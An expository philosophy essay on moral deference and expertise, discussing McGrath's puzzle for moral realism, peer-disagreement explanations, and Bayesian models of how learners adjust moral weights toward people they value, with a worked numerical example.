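Some anti-realists think that what is right for each person depends on that person's own values. If so, a match of values is the right test, as it was for the diner who simply disliked meat. Others think it depends on the moral code of the person's culture, in which case the diner should follow whoever knows that code best, even if that person doesn't share the diner's values. Emotivists think that calling something wrong is like booing it. On their view there is nothing to be right about, so r has no meaning. But McGrath notes that their modern successors have worked hard to explain how moral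 judgements can still seem true or false.

Constructivists hold that moral truths follow from the commitments people have as agents. Korsgaard thinks all agents share some of these commitments, so there are right answers for everyone. McGrath points out that some people should be better than others at working those answers out. Other constructivists think commitments vary. On their view, a good adviser for the diner would have to start from the diner's own commitments and reason well from them. Such an adviser might disagree with many of the diner's present opinions and still be right by the diner's own standards, so counting how often the two agree would be a poor test even if realism is false.

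McGrath's *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011) presents a difficulty for realists based on moral deference, which means adopting someone else's moral view on their word. It seems odd for a man who sees nothing wrong with eating meat to believe it is wrong because his wife says so, although nobody would find it odd if he trusted her sense of direction. If there are moral facts that are hard to discover, some people should be better at discovering them, and deferring to those people should be no stranger than deferring to a geographer.

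Only "pure" deference seems odd in this way. If the wife knew more about farms, or if the man was too tired or angry to think clearly, it would make sense for him to trust her. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* uses this to explain why pure deference seems odd. Two people who know the same facts and are equally intelligent and unbiased are peers, and it is unreasonable on any subject to abandon your own view entirely for a peer's.

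McGrath argued in 2011 that moral deference seems suspicious because people want to understand why an act is right, and taking someone's word for it doesn't give them that understanding. The rival paper replies that deference would still seem suspicious if a neurosurgeon were going to erase your memory of your reasoning afterwards, leaving you with no understanding either way.

The peer explanation is plausible for someone who has no evidence that the other person judges better. But a realist can object that good moral judgement may be a separate ability, in which two equally intelligent and well-informed people could differ. The paper allows that moral experts may exist, and that people may sometimes defer to them without doing anything suspicious. In the interview, McGrath also concludes that moral deference is not wrong in principle and that the special difficulty is identifying the experts.

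### Learning from the people one values

Children start learning right from wrong without first identifying a moral expert. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) models how people learn to balance the welfare of different individuals, in their own groups and in wider society. The learner uses Bayesian inference to work out, from other people's actions and judgements, how much weight those people give to each individual's welfare. It then adjusts its own weights towards those of people it values and towards its own attachments and feelings, without comparing them with an independent moral standard.

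A simplified example shows how moving towards people one values could either correct a learner's starting values or entrench them. Suppose a learner gives a relative's welfare a weight of 1 and a stranger's a weight of w. Its parent gives strangers a weight of 0.2, and a stranger it knows gives them 0.8. If each influences the learner in proportion to how much the learner values them, then

new w = (0.2 + 0.8 × w) / (1 + w).

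A learner that starts at 0.1 moves to 0.25, then 0.32, and settles at about 0.36. One that starts at 0.9 moves to 0.48, then 0.40, and settles at the same value, so the starting value has no lasting effect. Whether this is a correction depends on which agents the learner observes, because if the stranger also gave strangers a weight of 0.2, every learner would end up at 0.2.

The result is very different if the learner values people for sharing its values. Suppose it listens only to people whose weights are within 0.3 of its own. A learner that starts at 0.4 then listens only to its parent and moves to 0.2, while a learner that starts at 0.6 listens only to the stranger and moves to 0.8. Each ends up agreeing completely with everyone it listens to, but if there is a single right answer, at least one of them is wrong.

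*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* describes an agent that values others according to how likely they are to share its values. It multiplies each other player's payoff by the probability that the player has the same utility function, then adds the result to its own payoff. It would give up 1 point to bring another player 4 if that probability was above 1/4, and would ignore the payoff of a player it was certain had a different utility function. This rule determines whom the agent helps and doesn't change its values. But a moral learner that valued people this way, and learned only from those it valued, would rarely learn from anyone who could correct it.

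The learner's own feelings can break this pattern. Someone whose family gives outsiders little weight may become fond of one, and then revise their general view to fit. Similarly, McGrath thinks attitudes to same-sex couples shifted quickly in the 1990s because public figures whom people already loved came out as gay. But a bad experience with one outsider could lower the weight someone gives to all of them in the same way, and the learner could not tell from the feeling alone which change was an improvement.
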